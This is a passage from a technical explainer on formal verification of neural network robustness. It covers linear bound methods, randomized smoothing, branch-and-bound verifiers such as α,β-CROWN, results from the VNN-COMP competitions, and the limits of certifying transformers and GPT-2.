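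With α = 0 instead, the lower expression would be −0.5x + 0.2, which falls to −0.3 at x = 1, so the bound would be no better than the one from interval arithmetic. CROWN chooses each slope to fit its own ReLU closely, but here every slope from 0 to 1 leaves the same area between the line and the ReLU, so the fit at one neuron can't be used to identify the slope that gives the best final bound. Later verifiers such as α-CROWN tune the slopes directly for that bound.

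Each substitution handles a whole layer with one matrix multiplication. Every layer needs its own pass back to the input, so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the depth. Linear programming needs two solver runs for every unit, and each run takes many steps. Substitution saves computation but can loosen the bounds. Salman's group showed that CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method are the same computation with different rules for the slopes, so the barrier limits CROWN too.

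CROWN-style bounds can be much looser when the perturbation is limited by l2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The verifier computes its linear bounds over a box, and the smallest box around an l2 ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners √n·ρ from its center. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. α-CROWN reached a verified accuracy of 2.5% on it, while multiplying together limits on how much each layer can stretch distances gave 47.5%.

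Semidefinite programming (SDP), a more general kind of convex optimisation, can represent how neurons vary together, but it becomes impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues used SDP to derive a tighter linear bound that adds just one parameter per layer. Their verifier reached 63.5% on the same network, taking about 73 seconds per image.

### Randomized smoothing

All of these verifiers need a network's weights and must bound every layer. Randomized smoothing only needs the network's answers, so its cost depends on how long the network takes to run and not on how hard it is to analyse. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard analysis in 2019. They start from any classifier f and define a new one, g, by a vote over noisy copies of the input:

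g(x) = the class c that maximises the probability that f(x + δ) = c,

where δ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, give the l2 radius within which g's answer cannot change as

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

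Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which f divides the input space with a flat boundary. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64, and moving x straight towards it by that distance splits the vote evenly. Cohen's group proved that no classifier with the same vote can lose its majority over a shorter distance.

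Their smoothed ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. ImageNet's photographs are far larger than the images in MIPVerify's tests, and the usual task has 1,000 classes. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification. Lei and colleagues improved on that method by 5.3% on average across all radii, and by up to 11.6% at larger ones. The models are also much larger than anything an exact verifier has handled. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) combines a denoiser of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million.

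### The limits of a smoothed certificate

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not the original network f, so someone who deploys f has no guarantee. Deploying g means classifying many noisy copies of each input, and the noise can reduce accuracy. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each input. Its certificate requires σ to stay constant throughout the certified region, so the method uses a second smoothed model to choose σ and certify that it doesn't change. This adds about 60% to the computation at inference.

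Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the verifier classifies many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound in place of p_A. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which over 50,000 images could mean about 50 false certificates. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is about 3.2σ, and using 100,000 copies raises it only to about 3.8σ.

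This sampling takes time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. One diffusion-based method took 52 minutes for one image with only 10,000 samples, though Lei's group reduced the computation needed for inference by an average factor of 85 compared with diffusion-based smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. The method approximates the network as linear near each input, so its certificates probably depend on that approximation's accuracy.

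The l2 guarantee is also weak against the l∞ changes that MIPVerify usually checks. For an input with n values, the largest l∞ box inside an l2 ball of radius r has radius r/√n. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so an l2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of about 0.0017 per value, less than half of one brightness level out of 255. Even for MNIST's 784 pixels, covering ε = 0.1 takes an l2 radius of 2.8. With 100,000 samples and a unanimous vote, σ would have to be at least 0.74 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, enough noise to obscure most of the digit.

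## The case for a purpose-built exact solver, and the competition results

An auditor who needs an exact answer about a trained network can still look for a better solver if the MILP solver doesn't finish. Bunel and colleagues asked how much a solver written for neural networks could outperform a general one. They showed that the exact verifiers of 2017 all use branch and bound. The verifiers differ in the order they examine cases, how they split a case and how they bound it, so a researcher can replace one part and keep the rest.

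### What a specialised solver can change

Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers all split a problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU fixed as on and the other with it fixed as off. When choosing the ReLU, Reluplex prioritises the one it has repaired most often, Planet doesn't prioritise any, and MILP solvers use general rules that ignore the network's layers. Neither Reluplex nor Planet ranks the cases left to solve.

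Their bounds differ more. In the earlier example of a ReLU with l = −1 and u = 3, the triangle relaxation limits the output at x = 0 to 0.75, while Reluplex's looser relaxation lets it reach u.

Bunel's group changed all of these parts. Their solver works on the case with the lowest bound first, and it recomputes every ReLU's bounds after each split. A split shrinks the set of allowed inputs, which narrows the ranges of later ReLUs and tightens their triangles, whereas Planet keeps the triangles it computed at the start. The new solver can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs, by cutting one input's range in half. The best version, BaBSB, tries every possible cut with Wong and Kolter's fast bounds and keeps the one that raises the lower bound most.

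The hardest test was a set of 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a two-hour limit per property on a single processor core. To represent MILP, the group wrote a verifier called MIPplanet, which runs Gurobi on the same encoding as MIPVerify, with bounds from Planet's relaxation.

Reluplex solved 79.26% of the properties, more than Planet or MIPplanet. BaBSB solved 98.40% with a limit of only an hour per property, and reached Reluplex's total in about a hundredth of the time. MILP had performed far better than Reluplex on Tjeng's small MNIST networks, so the best choice among the older methods depended on the problem.

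BaBSB won by doing more work on each case, which meant it needed far fewer cases. On a sample of 20 properties, it spent 1.81 seconds per case, against 0.017 for MIPplanet. Using fast bounds to choose each split reduced the number of cases about tenfold. Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself. A version that split ReLUs, as Planet does, but recomputed the bounds after each split clearly outperformed Planet.

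The advantage disappeared on easy problems. For 500 properties of a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions, most solvers, including MIPplanet, finished everything in about ten seconds. The group also varied the size of some synthetic networks and found that every method slowed down in much the same way as the number of inputs or units grew, or as the property came closer to failing. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the problem itself.

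ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box into smaller boxes is practical. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. In a 2020 follow-up, Bunel's group returned to splitting ReLUs and added a fast estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. This worked on convolutional networks with many inputs, where earlier methods had often failed.

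### How α,β-CROWN works

Nearly two seconds per case is slow for a network with 300 ReLUs, and most of that time goes to solving linear programs. Huan Zhang and collaborators developed α,β-CROWN, which replaces those programs with CROWN's substitution method and then recovers the lost precision in stages.

The α stage tunes the slopes of the lower lines. In the earlier example of two identical units, a slope of α gives a lower bound of 0.2 − |α − 0.5|. Gradient ascent moves α in the direction that raises the bound and ends at α = 0.5. In a real network, the verifier tunes the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs together. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early gives a looser bound that is still valid.

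The β stage deals with splits. Fixing a ReLU as "on" requires its input to be at least zero, and the network inputs that satisfy this condition usually don't form a box. CROWN's last step only works on a box, so the verifier moves the condition into the expression it minimises.

Suppose that the linear lower bound on the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.3, that both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and that the current case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Ignoring the condition gives a minimum of −1.7, which settles nothing. The verifier instead subtracts β(x₁ + x₂), where β is a multiplier of at least zero. The subtracted term is never negative within this case, so the new expression still gives a valid lower bound. Its minimum over the whole box is

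0.3 − 2|1 − β|,

and gradient ascent raises this to 0.3 at β = 1. The bound is now positive, so the verifier discards the case without having called a solver. Once the search has split every unstable ReLU, only a linear program remains, and the best multipliers give its exact minimum. The method is therefore complete.

Bounding a case this way takes little more than matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once. BaBSB used tight bounds to keep the number of cases small, whereas α,β-CROWN uses looser bounds and processes many more cases.

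Later versions add cutting planes, extra constraints like those Anderson's group had added to MILP. GCP-CROWN uses cuts from a MILP solver, and BICCOS infers them from the branch-and-bound search. Another addition eliminates parts of a case that cannot contain a counterexample. It cut the running time by more than half on networks that certify a controller's stability, according to the team's entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

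Shiqi Wang, Huan Zhang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with MIPplanet in 2021. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit per property, MIPplanet averaged about 47 minutes and timed out on 68% of the properties, while β-CROWN averaged about two minutes and timed out on 3%. Some of the gap comes from hardware, because Gurobi ran on a CPU and β-CROWN on a GPU. But using a GPU well is one of the main reasons to write a specialized solver.

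For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a general solver on a MILP formulation, with bounds from α-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team credits that formulation to Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake in its description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

### The verification competitions

Papers on new verifiers often introduce their own benchmarks, which makes their timings hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has provided shared benchmarks every year since 2020.

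MIPVerify entered only the first competition, which had eight teams and five benchmarks. *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes that competition as a friendly event with no winner. Teams used their own machines, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so nobody can rank MIPVerify from the results. MILP was still competitive. SAIL (2020), at Imperial College London, reported that its MILP-based verifier, Venus, was among the top performers on several benchmarks.

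From 2021, the organisers ran every tool on rented machines of similar cost. α,β-CROWN won in 2021, and Venus came seventh of twelve. By 2022, the top three tools all used GPUs and branch and bound. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported a fourth consecutive win for Zhang's team. α,β-CROWN won again in 2025 and 2026.

Under the 2025 rules, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned nothing for an undecided problem, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points. Speed earned no bonus, but each problem had a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark could total at most six hours. NeuralSAT, which combines a logic solver with bound propagation, came second, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

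Thirteen tools competed in July 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, and these were the top four:

| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

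NeuralSAT would have finished third if it had left the 94 problems in the last column unanswered.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, a competition organiser, recently built Vibecheck in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it. It combines slope tuning, a MILP solver and its own GPU-based branch and bound. Programming effort used to be a good reason to prefer a general solver, because Gurobi's developers had already done most of the programming. That reason is weaker if two people with a coding agent can come within 3% of the winning score in two months.

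SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much exact search adds. It runs a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these don't settle the problem. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, compared with 94% for α,β-CROWN. Branch and bound explains only part of the difference, because SuperSimple also handled fewer kinds of network, but a large part of the competition couldn't be decided without exact search.

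Tools have also made clear progress on old problems. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a time limit of less than two minutes per problem. In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days on the same kind of query, and it never finished some of them. Another benchmark turns 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. Four tools solved all 100 of its problems. This doesn't contradict the hardness theorems, because random formulas of that size are easy for a modern logic solver.

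### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition grew from 855,600 parameters in 2020 to 138 million in 2022, but this doesn't show that exact verification became about 160 times more scalable. The 2022 network is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, and some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Most of the network's ReLUs then probably stay stable, which leaves the verifier little to search. Other problems allow all 150,528 pixel values to change, so the benchmark's difficulty varies widely.

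The 2026 results for α,β-CROWN show little relation to size:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

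The tools solved traffic-sign problems only by finding counterexamples. They proved no robustness properties of those networks, whose units output only −1 or 1. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks excluded problems that CROWN could already prove, so their solve rates look low compared with those of the other benchmarks.

The ReluSplitter benchmark uses a generator that rewrites a network so that some stable ReLUs become unstable but its outputs stay the same. The same property then takes longer to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 problems, while PyRAT solved 94.

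Even networks trained for verification can overwhelm the best solver. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 checks timed out. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | ε | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images proved robust | Timeouts |
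|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

At ε = 8/255, both networks are far more accurate than the one Xiao's group trained in 2018, and the share of images proved robust is well above that network's 20.27%. Better training, better solvers and the longer time limit all contributed.

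At ε = 2/255, timeouts again make it impossible to tell which network is more robust, even after up to 1,000 seconds per image. The solver proves robustness on fewer images for the wider network, but if every image that timed out is robust, the wider network's share of robust images could be as high as 74.61%. The narrower network's share is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so the two ranges overlap.

### What the ranking leaves out

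Teams are allowed to adjust their tools to each benchmark before the competition, and in practice some have adjusted them to each network. Brix and colleagues add that the total score favours tools that support every benchmark. These advantages may not matter to a user with only one network.

In 2024, Matthias König and colleagues tested several verifiers as that user would, running them on 79 networks without tuning by the tools' developers. They found that no verifier was best throughout. The leading tools complemented each other, so running several in parallel could solve more problems than relying on one. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN also complemented each other on fully connected networks, where each solved many problems that the other could not.

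The 2026 results are more one-sided, with α,β-CROWN first or joint first on 21 of the 24 main benchmarks. That makes it a sensible default, but it could still fail on individual problems that a rival solves. Developers had also tuned it for the competition in a way that an ordinary user might not manage. König's result therefore gives users a good reason to try a second tool after a timeout, but less reason to doubt α,β-CROWN's overall lead.

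One of the three exceptions was the transformer benchmark, where a tool called ACT got a perfect score by claiming to prove all 200 properties. A claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had already excluded most properties with known counterexamples, so they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The competition didn't establish that ACT's 200 claimed proofs are correct, though they may be.

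### Transformers and large language models

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are hard for exact verifiers, and not only because of their size. Their attention layers multiply computed values together and apply a softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so MIPVerify's encoding cannot represent it exactly. α,β-CROWN can bound these operations and split their input ranges into smaller intervals, but this doesn't produce exactly linear cases, as splitting a ReLU at zero does.

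The competition's vision transformers are also simplified. They have two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Pixel values could change by at most 1/255, but α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 properties undecided with a limit of 100 seconds per problem.

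The competition's language benchmark tests verifiers on a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not on the language model that supplies its input. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. A proof covers the classifier's response to a box of such lists, but does not establish whether Sentence-BERT places every harmless rewording inside that box.

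*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a complete language model, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. The method checks whether small changes to the numerical representation of the input text can change which token (a word or word fragment) the model chooses next. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified that the choice would stay the same in 20 of 50 samples.

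These certificates are weaker than MIPVerify's proofs because they rely on an estimated error, multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2 removed all the false certificates that random sampling and attacks had exposed, though others may remain. It also lowered the certified share from 54% to 40%. Current large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2. Each certificate also covers only one token, while a typical answer contains hundreds.
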